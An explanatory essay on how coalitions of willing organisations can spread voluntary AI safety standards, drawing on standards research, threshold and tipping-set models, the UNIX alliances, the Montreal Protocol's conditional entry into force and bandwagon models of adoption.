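# Building coalitions of willing organisations to spread AI safety standards

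## Voluntary safety standards and the problem of going first

A voluntary safety standard is a written set of requirements, aimed at preventing harm, that no law requires an organisation to follow when it first adopts them. Some of these standards later become law, and others become a condition of doing business. In artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release more capable systems every few months before legislation catches up, people worried about severe accidents and misuse have looked to voluntary standards since at least 2019. One way to spread such a standard is to begin with the organisations that will adopt it freely and count on the rest to follow, partly because they fear being left out. The first organisations form a coalition, agreeing to adopt or write a standard before everyone concerned is willing. But someone has to go first, and doing so with a safety standard can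 be expensive.

### Kinds of standard

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 paper by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, uses the definition of a standard shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, a standard is a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Such documents vary widely in strictness.

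Technical specifications are the strictest type of standard. *When it comes to types of standards, seven is the magic number*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, defines a specification as a set of objectively verifiable, non-negotiable requirements. One example is the dimensions of a shipping container, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

A process standard governs how an organisation works and specifies little about what it produces. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, describes process standards for AI as repeatable guidance on matters such as risk management and transparency reporting. An auditor can establish that a company followed the procedure, but this does not guarantee that its system is safe. A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting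 on the results. It is close to a process standard that a company writes for itself.

Codes of practice and codes of conduct are looser. BSI describes a code of practice as recommendations and supporting guidance on current good practice. A code of conduct is usually a list of behavioural commitments that organisations sign. Readers can often tell the type of document from its wording. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that requirements contain "shall" and "shall not".

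### Formal bodies and coalitions

Formal standards bodies work by broad consensus. ISO is a network of some 170 national standards bodies, and IEC is made up of one national committee per country, each of which appoints experts from industry, government and universities. Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, lists two more bodies that matter for AI: the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI in 2018, and by the time Roberts and Ziosi wrote, 45 countries took part and another 25 observed. Consensus does not require unanimity, and Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, notes that small changes to a draft are often enough to reach it.

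The slow procedure gives a standard more weight with governments. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. European Union law goes further and presumes that a high-risk AI system complies with the corresponding parts of the AI Act if it conforms to standards that European bodies wrote at the Commission's request.

The second route starts with a few willing organisations. Kerry mentions two AI consortia that run parallel to the formal bodies. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes technical standards for authenticating media, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the Forum's members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies can agree on a document without waiting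 for 45 national delegations, but nobody else has had a say in it.

Coalitions of this sort have set standards more successfully than formal bodies before. ISO tried to write the standards for the internet with little success, because support went to newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) concludes that open, iterative standard-setting can outpace more rigid approaches, and warns that unless formal bodies can set standards faster, the practices of large corporate platforms will remain the default standard.

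### Why formal bodies struggle with AI

Roberts and Ziosi studied what formal standards bodies can and cannot do for advanced AI. Many bodies do not disclose who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset shows who has adopted which, so they interviewed 50 experts, using prepared questions with room to depart from them. The interviewees came from formal bodies, competing institutions such as business consortia, and governments and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose this range because people who write standards for a living have an interest in there being more of them. The test case was fairness in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

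Speed was the most obvious problem. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Fast-track procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard. Efforts to include more people slowed the work further, because newcomers who could not regularly attend reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

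Participation was also uneven. Some large technology companies pay experts to work on standards full time and place them on several national committees at once, which gives the companies considerable influence where each country has one vote. An interviewee contrasted these experts with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours a week for the work. Yet some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

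Fairness was hard to standardise because standards bodies settle disputes on technical grounds and people disagree about what is fair. Under an American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it falls below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

Few organisations were adopting existing AI standards, though ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, was an exception. Interviewees said they were overwhelmed by overlapping documents from formal standards bodies, consortia and government institutes.

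Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work of setting AI standards. Formal bodies would keep to "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-understood problems and management procedures that an auditor can certify. Consortia and government AI safety institutes would write "leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing a new model, and the formal standards would draw on them. For example, the engineering consortium MLCommons already publishes safety benchmarks that could fill in the evaluation step of a more general standard. Roberts and Ziosi rejected replacing the formal bodies with newer organisations, which lack the ties to governments and the certification schemes that give companies a reason to comply. They also rejected speeding up the formal bodies, because haste would weaken the consensus procedures that make formal standards worth having.

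Fairness is probably a harder case than, say, protecting a model from theft, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. Events in Europe have since supported their finding on speed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, and the first standard did not appear until October 2026. It covers quality management, a trailing-edge subject of the kind Roberts and Ziosi would leave to a formal body. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and referred companies to a code of practice.

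The EU's AI standards are delayed, and their development also seems not to be open enough, judging by the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In the United States, the national standards institute, NIST, has begun issuing preliminary "zero drafts", which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) links to industry's urgent demand for faster work.

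### Why the first adopter may lose

A coalition can write a standard sooner. Whether anyone has a reason to join it depends on the kind of problem the standard addresses.

A plug or a file format becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. Cihon's example is the telephone, which is more useful if it can call many others than if it can reach only the same model. Once such a standard is in place, nobody gains by leaving it. Standards that limit pollution lack this incentive. A factory that filters its smoke bears the whole cost, while its neighbours get most of the benefit, and a rival without filters breathes the same cleaner air and can charge lower prices. The rival is free riding, because it benefits from the factory's restraint without sharing the cost. Cihon calls standards against this sort of harm "enforced standards", because they need an institution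 that checks compliance and offers adopters a benefit that outsiders cannot get. Most AI safety standards are of this kind. Roberts and Ziosi similarly note that an AI model runs perfectly well without a safety standard, whereas railway track of the wrong gauge is useless.

Costly standards sometimes spread. Certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet Cihon counts over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Firms paid because the certificate raised their standing with environmental regulators. Cihon adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects more difficulty with AI research because safety procedures inside a laboratory are not directly connected to the products customers buy.

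*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes the burdens that careful development places on a company. The company pays for testing and for research into social effects, accepts limits on what its product can do, and gives up some lucrative products altogether. It also loses time, which is the most serious burden if the largest reward goes to whoever is first to market.

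In a hypothetical example, two companies share a market worth 10. Testing costs a company 1, and each untested system brings an expected loss of 1 to each company, since an accident damages the whole industry. If both test, they split the market evenly and end with 4 each. If neither tests, they end with 3 each. If only one tests, it releases its system later and gets 3 of the market, while its rival gets 7. After costs and losses, this first adopter has 1, the worst result in the example, and its rival has 6. A company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whether its rival tests (6 instead of 4) or not (3 instead of 1). This creates a collective action problem in which both companies skip the tests and end up worse off than if both had tested.

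Other industries face the same temptation. Askell and her co-authors think that drug companies, for instance, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market penalise them for failures. These pressures looked weaker to them in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. States can also free ride on one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages.

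The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues call uncertain. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers, and in some industries they do better than the leader. If the same is true of AI, a careful company gives up less than the example suggests. Askell and colleagues also name conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large gains if all cooperate, large losses if none does, little to gain by cheating, and little to lose if others fail to reciprocate. The last condition is the main difficulty for a coalition, because its first members commit before they know who will follow.

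### The idea in AI safety writing

Cihon's report was an early attempt to bring standards into AI safety. He found the leading laboratories "conspicuously absent" from standards work and urged them to hire or train people to do it. He also suggested that some standards might do better if a smaller group developed them independently and later handed them to an international body, which is the basic idea behind a coalition.

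In 2022 O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people concerned with AI risk publish. Their case was mostly about law. They argued that safety rules in the United States often begin as practices that an informal network of industry experts converges on. A private standards body then turns some of these practices into standards, which regulation later refers to. If nobody wrote down good safety practice for very advanced AI in time, lawmakers would have no standards to refer to. They proposed that AI safety researchers join existing standards bodies, that practitioners from different companies meet to compare practices, and that someone investigate creating a new body for AI safety standards that could start or update a standard very quickly and publish it for free. They also noted that American law gives standard-setting special antitrust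 protection, so rivals can work on safety together at less legal risk.

By early 2024, discussion on the forum had turned to collaboration between laboratories. The idea was for them to publish their safety practices wherever possible and to share the more sensitive ones, mainly techniques that might also help a rival build a more capable model, within an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

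The sharpest objection to the 2022 proposal came from a reader who commented that standards could easily slow the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible, who ignores them, reach the most powerful AI first. The reader also doubted that compliance would make anyone safe, since a safe developer would have to go beyond any standard. Another commenter, who had written an earlier report on the subject and supported the proposal, conceded that standards seldom influence the leaders in a field and mostly spread the leaders' good practices to everyone else.

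One reply in the thread was that leading companies have the resources to comply and, because they are under more public scrutiny, will want to be seen taking part. O'Keefe and colleagues had already argued more convincingly in their proposal that a standard makes good practice easier to adopt. A company with a precise text to follow needs less trial and error, and specialists who learn the standard at one firm can apply it at the next.

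A ready-made standard helps with the parts of safety practice that are burdensome mainly because each company has to invent them, such as a procedure for reporting incidents. It helps much less with a test that delays a release by a month, because even a well-drafted standard doesn't remove the delay. A careful company that adopts such a test is still at a disadvantage unless it gets something in return or its rivals come under pressure to do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects customers, investors and insurers to apply some of that pressure until formal requirements exist.

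## How many adopters are enough, and which ones

A careful company stops being at a disadvantage once enough of its rivals accept the same rules, but the number needed differs from company to company. An organisation's threshold is the number of others that must adopt a standard before it will. Critical mass is the number or set of adopters beyond which the rest join without further persuasion. Sociologists and economists have modelled both since the 1970s, using examples such as riots, airline security and computer standards. An organiser can use their models to decide whom to approach first and to recognise situations in which a coalition will not grow however well it starts.

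### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. Its main example is a riot. The more people riot, the smaller each rioter's chance of arrest, so a cautious person joins only after many others have. A person's threshold is the point where, in their view, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, new technologies and leaving a boring lecture. It also fits safety standards, because a company loses less by restraining itself when its competitors do the same.

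He asks the reader to imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Raising one person's threshold by one reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

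Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Average enthusiasm is also a poor predictor of what a group will do. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, they would be far keener on average than either crowd, but nobody would start. So a coalition that fails to grow may have been just one member short, and full membership doesn't prove that the members believe in the standard.

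If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then the share that has joined one step later is r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot stopped at around six people or fewer. Just above that, nearly everyone joined, because the wider spread included enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing past the point where it had stopped before.

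People also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others, just as companies watch some rivals more closely than others. Suppose 48 of the 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If a friend counts double, this person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. When Granovetter's colleague simulated friendships in the original crowd, the chain that had brought in all 100 usually broke, and for most of the settings tested the most common result was one rioter. In the altered crowd, friendships rarely raised the total above five or ten. A plan in which each new member brings in exactly one more is therefore very fragile, and an organiser is safer starting with a group large enough to bring in several members at once.

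The economist Thomas Schelling was working on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same group may have several stable outcomes. An industry could therefore be stuck with almost no adopters even though universal adoption, once reached, would also last.

### Why firms that agree may still wait

Economists encountered this problem when studying technical standards, where network effects are strong. Margolis, an economist who is sceptical of network effects, complains that his colleagues are so taken with new technologies that they treat them as unprecedented.

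Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether network effects could keep an industry on its existing standard when a better one is available. They showed that this cannot happen if all firms have the same preferences and know it. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have, since it gains from matching them. The firm before it can foresee this and switches too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can switch safely.

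The reasoning fails when firms are unsure of one another's preferences. Two firms might both gain if both switched, and each would follow the other, but neither is keen enough to switch first and risk being alone, so both keep the old standard. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". They also consider how far communication can overcome it. Talking helps most when all the firms prefer the change, because then none of them has a reason to mislead the others.

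This result gives a coalition's organiser an easy first task, asking firms privately whether they would sign if others did. Sometimes that is enough to get an industry to adopt a standard. But the result depends on each firm gaining when it matches the others, and safety standards have weak network effects. If one developer's adoption makes a safety standard more attractive to the next, it will more often be because the companies share a risk.

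### Shared risk and tipping sets

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004), terrorists had checked the bag containing the bomb onto another airline in Malta, where security was minimal. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed that someone had done so in Malta. The paper presents a general model of such cases, in which one organisation's safety depends on the precautions of others.

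An airline in the model can pay for strict screening of its own bags, but it cannot recheck bags transferred from other airlines. Its screening is worth less if those airlines are careless, because "you only die once", as Heal and Kunreuther put it, and screening its own bags cannot save a plane that a transferred bag destroys. As more airlines screen, the risk from transferred bags shrinks and each remaining airline has more reason to pay. If the losses simply added up, other airlines' precautions would make everyone safer without changing anyone's decision, and no airline could tip the rest into screening.

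In Heal and Kunreuther's numerical example, each of three airlines loses 1,000 if a bomb explodes on one of its planes. Airlines 1 and 2 can buy screening for 85 each. Airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others, and its screening costs 200. While airline 3 does not screen, screening is worth at most 63 to each of the other two, so neither buys it. Airline 3 doesn't buy it either, because screening is worth only 162 to it when the others don't screen. But if airline 3 does screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others, so both buy it.

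All three airlines are better off if they all screen. Without screening, the expected loss is 433 for each of the first two airlines and 352 for the third. With it, they pay 85, 85 and 200. Airline 3 would lose 38 (200 minus 162) by screening alone, but the other two save 348 each once everyone screens, so they could easily afford to pay airline 3 to start.

Heal and Kunreuther (2010) define a tipping set more formally in *Social Reinforcement*. Suppose there are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody adopts and one in which everybody does. A group is a tipping set if, once its members commit to adopting, the only stable outcome is for everyone to adopt. When each organisation influences all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the organisations whose adoption most raises the value of adopting for the rest. In the airline model, the smallest tipping set is also the cheapest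 to persuade.

The organisations whose adoption would bring in the rest may not be the ones most willing to join. In one example with ten participants, participant 1 gets 0.91 from keeping the old practice, participant 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to participant 10, who gets 9.1. Adopting the new practice is worth 1 for each other participant who has adopted it. If participant 10 adopts first, participant 1 follows because 1 is more than 0.91, then participant 2 follows because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on until all ten have adopted. If participant 9 adopts first instead, participants 1 to 8 follow, but participant 10 keeps the old practice because joining the other nine is worth only 9, which is less than 9.1.

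Participant 10 is a holdout, an organisation that matters to the standard's success but declines to join. Without it, participant 9 has only eight fellow adopters and, unless it is committed to staying, would do better returning to its old 8.19. Once participant 9 leaves, participant 8 has the same reason to go, and so on back through the earlier adopters. Nine of the ten prefer universal adoption, but only participant 10 can bring it about, and it slightly prefers things as they are. A coalition that recruits only willing organisations could therefore sign up nine of the ten here and then lose them.

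Shared risk doesn't always produce tipping. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper gives the example of a fully effective vaccine, which protects a person from everyone else's infections. The more neighbours are vaccinated, the less reason that person has to get the vaccine. Research is similar if discoveries leak, because a firm that expects to learn from a rival's success has less reason to pay for its own research. In both cases, early adopters make adoption less attractive to others, so there is no critical mass.

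An AI safety standard may combine these effects. If one developer's accident would bring public anger or emergency regulation on the whole industry, a careful developer is like an airline that receives unchecked bags, and testing becomes more worthwhile as others test. Published safety research is more like the leaking discoveries, since a developer can use the results without paying for them. Protection against theft might tip even more easily. Heal and Kunreuther point out that when attackers choose the least protected target, each airline that improves its security increases the danger to those that have not. Thieves looking for the least guarded AI model could create the same problem for developers. An organiser would do well to separate these parts of a standard, because a coalition can spread some much more easily than others.

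### An example with ten developers

A simpler example shows how much outsiders' payoffs matter. Ten AI developers are deciding whether to sign a safety standard. A developer that signs loses 5.5 but gains 2, plus 1 for every other signatory, perhaps because each one makes an industry-wide accident less likely. A developer that stays out gets 0.

A developer that signs alongside n others gains 2 + n − 5.5, or n − 3.5. It loses 3.5 if it signs alone and 0.5 if three others have signed, but gains 0.5 if four have. Four committed signatories are therefore enough to bring in the other six, and when all ten have signed, each is 5.5 better off than if nobody had. The first four need to be committed because each has only three fellow signatories, and so loses 0.5 until a fifth developer joins. Once five have signed, each is better off staying, so the group no longer depends on loyalty.

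The critical number falls if one developer has more influence. Suppose its signature is worth 3 to each of the others, because it is the largest company or many of them depend on it. That developer and any one of the other nine would then be a tipping set, since together they make signing worth 0.5 to everyone else. An organiser who secured that developer first would need two signatures in total instead of four.

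Now suppose customers dislike signatories' slower releases, and each non-signatory earns an extra 1.2 for every signatory. The signatories' cost of 5.5 already includes the business they lose. Staying out is now worth 1.2n and signing is still worth n − 3.5, so signing is worth 3.5 + 0.2n less.

| Other signatories | Value of signing | Value of staying out, no extra business | Value of staying out, with extra business | Shortfall from signing, with extra business |
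|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.8 | 5.3 |

Each new member makes joining less attractive to the next developer. Neither four committed signatories nor nine are enough to persuade anyone else to join. With nine signed up, the tenth developer would earn 10.8 outside the coalition and 5.5 inside it. All ten would still be better off if everyone signed than if nobody did, so this is a larger version of the testing dilemma that Askell and colleagues described.

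Even a smaller extra income for outsiders can prevent tipping. If a non-signatory earned 0.5 per signatory, signing would be more profitable than staying out only if eight others had already signed. At 0.7, it would never be more profitable, even if all nine others had signed. An organiser can count likely members fairly easily, but whether any number of them is enough depends on how much business an outsider would win at their expense, which is harder to find out.

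### The experiment behind the 25 percent figure

Writers on social change often say that a committed minority of about a quarter can change a whole group. The figure comes from an experiment in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Earlier estimates ranged from 10 percent, in simulations of language, to 30 or 40 percent, in studies of women in male-dominated organisations. Nobody had tested them by varying only the size of the minority.

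Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members of a group at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody saw the choices of other pairs or knew how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a different name to try to get the others to switch.

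The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one minority below 25 percent and one at or above it. None of the smaller minorities succeeded, and the largest of them made up 21 percent. On average, only 6 percent of the ordinary participants in their groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities, which ranged from 25 to 31 percent, won over a majority. Those between 25 and 27 percent reached 72 to 100 percent of participants. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

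The result matched a model in which people choose whichever name is more likely to earn them money, given their recent meetings. When fitted to participants who took account of about 12 past rounds, the model predicts a tipping point of 24.3 percent for a large population. Longer memories raise the figure, but it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal value.

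There are good reasons not to apply the experiment's result to a handful of AI companies. All names for a face were equally good, so participants lost nothing by changing names once their partners had changed too. A safety standard continues to cost money after everyone has adopted it. The experiment therefore resembles the first version of the ten-developer example, where outsiders gain nothing from others' restraint, and provides no evidence about the second. The confederates were also following instructions and had no shareholders to answer to, whereas a company that loses customers by going first may give up before the others can respond.

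The participants were also anonymous equals who met repeatedly, whereas AI developers know exactly who has signed, differ greatly in size and can negotiate before they decide. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in late 2025, so a quarter of them would be one and a half companies. The abruptness of the change probably does carry over, so a coalition just below its critical mass can look almost as hopeless as one far from it.

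### Close rivals and the two UNIX alliances

In these models, a new member makes a coalition either more or less attractive to everyone, but real companies care who the new member is. By the late 1980s, UNIX, an operating system from AT&T's laboratories, existed in many incompatible versions, and most computer makers said they wanted a common one. When AT&T began working closely on it with Sun Microsystems, a maker of engineering workstations, other manufacturers feared that Sun would get an advantage. In 1988 IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo and others formed the Open Software Foundation to write their own version, and AT&T, Sun and their supporters responded by forming a rival alliance, UNIX International.

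Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) tried to explain who joined which side in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*. They assumed that a firm values an alliance more the larger its combined membership, because a widely backed standard is more likely to win, and less if rivals belong, especially close ones. Nine firms can split between two alliances in 256 ways, counting the case where all of them join the same one. The researchers looked for splits in which no single firm would gain by changing sides. One of these came close to what happened in 1988, though it put some firms on the wrong side.

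This is one case, and Axelrod and colleagues knew the outcome before they built the prediction. Still, the trade-off is plausible and, unlike size alone, explains why Sun and Apollo, direct competitors in workstations, ended up in opposite alliances although each would have gained from a single standard. Two coalitions may also be worse than none if customers wait to see which will win. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (Van Wegberg, 2003) describes a long debate over whether competing coalitions prevent an industry from agreeing on a common standard.

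A safety coalition's first members can drive others away. If two close competitors write the text, a third may suspect that it suits their products and start a rival group, even if it has no objection to the safety rules. This suspicion is probably weaker for a rule on reporting accidents than for a technical format that determines whose software works. An organiser can reduce it by inviting competitors before the text is final, or by having a body that sells no products draft it. Both take time, and delay was one of the reasons for avoiding the formal standards bodies.

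### Putting the first group together

Someone still has to persuade the first members to accept a temporary loss. In the ten-developer example, a company that signs alone is 3.5 worse off, and it may doubt that three more will follow. An organiser can remove the risk of signing alone, shorten the time early signers spend alone, or compensate them for the loss.

A conditional pledge removes the risk because it takes effect only if enough others make it too. If the standard becomes binding when the fifth developer signs, no developer is ever bound with fewer than four others. Signatories lose nothing before that point, and each gains at least 0.5 after it. Each company also learns from the pledges what the others are willing to do, which is the information firms lack in Farrell and Saloner's account of waiting.

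Pledges are less reliable when outsiders gain from the members' restraint. In the example with the extra 1.2, a pledge that takes effect at five would leave the members with 0.5 each and the five outsiders with 6 each, so every developer would hope that five others sign. A pledge that requires all ten avoids this, because a company that refuses makes the whole agreement fail and gets 0 instead of 5.5. But it also lets a single holdout block everyone, so the organiser has to choose between a low trigger that encourages free riding and a high one that gives each company a veto. Either way, the pledge should lapse if membership later falls below the trigger. Otherwise a company could sign, wait for the rest to be bound and then leave.

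The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, successfully used a conditional start. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after those conditions were met. Enough ratified in time. Ratifying early carried little risk, because the limits on consumption did not apply until the treaty was in force. The first limit, a freeze at 1986 levels, began about half a year after that, according to the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990).

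Each half of the rule covers a weakness in the other. Under a simple count, eleven small countries could have brought the treaty into force with almost no effect on the ozone layer, while a few very large countries might have been enough if only consumption had mattered. The consumption test also let countries with more than a third of the total keep the treaty from taking effect, so negotiators could not ignore the largest users. The base year was already over when governments signed, so none could change its share.

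AI developers would need a comparable measure of size. They could use number of users, revenue or computing power, but companies keep some of these figures secret, and each company's share of the total changes quickly. A trigger based on last year's market could leave out a developer that has since become one of the most important. Proposals for laboratories to slow down together depend heavily on this kind of trigger.

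Simultaneous signing is simpler because it needs no formal trigger. If five developers sign on the same day, none of them spends time as the only member, and each can see the others sign. But if one company withdraws just before the ceremony, the other four must decide in a hurry whether to continue. Simultaneous signing also protects only those who sign that day, and it does nothing to stop outsiders from taking their customers later.

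Paying early adopters suits an industry where companies can't all adopt a standard at the same time. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) found that when an industry moves gradually from an old standard to a new one, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. Later adopters benefit from a standard already in use. Payment corrects some of this imbalance.

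It can also be cheap. Suppose that in the first version of the ten-developer example, companies decide one after another and each considers only how many have already signed. To break even, the first needs 3.5, the second 2.5, the third 1.5 and the fourth 0.5, for a total of 8. The remaining six join without payment. If each company instead expected to be the only signatory, it would need 3.5, so paying four would cost 14 and paying all ten would cost 35. The industry gains 55 from full adoption, so even 35 would be worth paying.

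It is hard to find someone who will pay. Heal and Kunreuther suggest a government or a trade association, and in their airline example the two other companies could pay. With ten companies, each would prefer the others to contribute, which is free riding again. Instead of cash, a coalition can offer its first members free technical help or more say over the text, although giving some companies extra influence may provoke the rivalry that split the UNIX makers.

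No payment of this kind starts a chain reaction if staying out grows more profitable with every new member. The Montreal Protocol dealt with that danger separately by requiring its members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose more of its export market as membership grew. The same change would make the second version of the ten-developer example work. If each signatory brought an outsider 1.2 but took away 1 in lost sales or access, signing would be better than staying out by 0.8n − 3.5. Four committed signatories would be slightly too few, but five would be enough to bring in the rest.

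## Fear of missing out as a reason to join

Fear of missing out is the expectation of losing business, influence or standing by staying outside while others join. The import ban in the Montreal Protocol gave governments a concrete reason to worry about staying outside the treaty. A company with this fear may join even if it thinks little of the standard, because it expects to lose more by staying out than by joining, and this becomes easier to believe as the list of members grows.

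### What a company can lose

The most tangible worry is losing customers. A coalition can create this worry deliberately if its members buy from the companies they want to recruit. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* tests a common account of how the quality management standard spread, in which European firms were the first to certify in large numbers and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had certificates. Consistent with this account, Terlaak and King (2007) found in *Follow the Small?* that American factories were more likely to certify if their industry sold to certified buyers or exported more of its output.

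AI developers mostly sell rival products, so a coalition of developers has few suppliers to pressure. It would need help from a gatekeeper, such as an insurer or a large customer, that controls access to something others need. A few developers, including Google and Microsoft, also rent computing power to other AI companies and could set conditions themselves, though a competitor that lost access might well complain to antitrust authorities.

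The easiest fear for a coalition to create is that of losing a say in the rules, because it controls its own drafting. It can reserve votes for members and announce a deadline for changes to the text. Some large technology companies pay experts to sit on standards committees full time, so they evidently think such influence is worth having. But this fear won't persuade organisations to join if they don't expect the standard to matter, or if the text is already final and the coalition plans no revisions.

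A coalition has less control over whether outsiders look irresponsible. It can publish a list of members, but people have to read it and care who is missing. *Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes Sancho, 2011) found that early adoption of the environmental standard ISO 14001 was more likely in countries with an active civil society and a government committed to environmental protection. Both factors mattered less in later phases. Outside critics may therefore be most useful to an organiser at the start, when too few organisations have joined for staying out to look irresponsible.

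Only a government can single a company out for regulation. A coalition can offer regulators the text of its standard and ask them to inspect members less often, a benefit firms hoped for when they paid for ISO 14001 certificates. It cannot promise that regulators will agree.

### Two kinds of pressure

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, modelled how such fears spread a practice through a group of organisations. In a bandwagon, organisations adopt a practice because of how many others already have, regardless of what they know about its merits. The model includes two kinds of pressure. Institutional pressure is the fear of looking different from the many organisations that have adopted, and competitive pressure is the fear of falling below the average if many competitors profit from adopting.

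Institutional pressure grows as customers, investors and staff come to see a practice as normal. A company that has not adopted the practice then looks odd and risks losing their support, even if the practice achieves nothing.

Companies feel competitive pressure because they are compared with their rivals. Suppose nine of ten competitors adopt a practice whose value is unclear. The nine will all suffer if it fails, but the tenth will fall behind all of them if it succeeds. A manager whose shareholders compare the company with its industry may therefore pay for the practice too, even if they think it will probably fail.

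Earlier adopters can also influence a company without frightening it. It may simply assume that they know something it doesn't.

### How the bandwagon model works

A follow-up by the same researchers, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restates the 1993 model as one equation:

B = I + (A × n)

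I is the organisation's own estimate of what it would gain or lose by adopting, n is the number of organisations that have already adopted, and A is the ambiguity of the returns, meaning how unclear the possible outcomes and their probabilities are. The organisation adopts if B is above zero. Organisations that expect a profit adopt first. Their adoption raises n, which may be enough to make the organisation with the smallest expected loss adopt too, and the process repeats until a round adds no new adopters.

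Each reluctant organisation therefore has a threshold, as rioters do in Granovetter's model, but here the threshold depends on ambiguity (A). If an organisation knows exactly what a practice will do for it, A is zero and other adopters make no difference. The less clear the returns are, the more weight it gives to each earlier adopter.

Take ten companies whose own estimates fall in steps of 1, from a gain of 0.5 for the first to a loss of 8.5 for the tenth. Nine of them expect to lose, and the average estimate is a loss of 4. The number that adopt depends on A:

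| Ambiguity (A) | Companies that adopt |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 |

At 0.4, the first adopter creates a pressure of 0.4, which is less than the second company's expected loss of 0.5, so the second company doesn't join. At 0.95, each new adopter adds just enough pressure to bring in the next, and all ten companies join.

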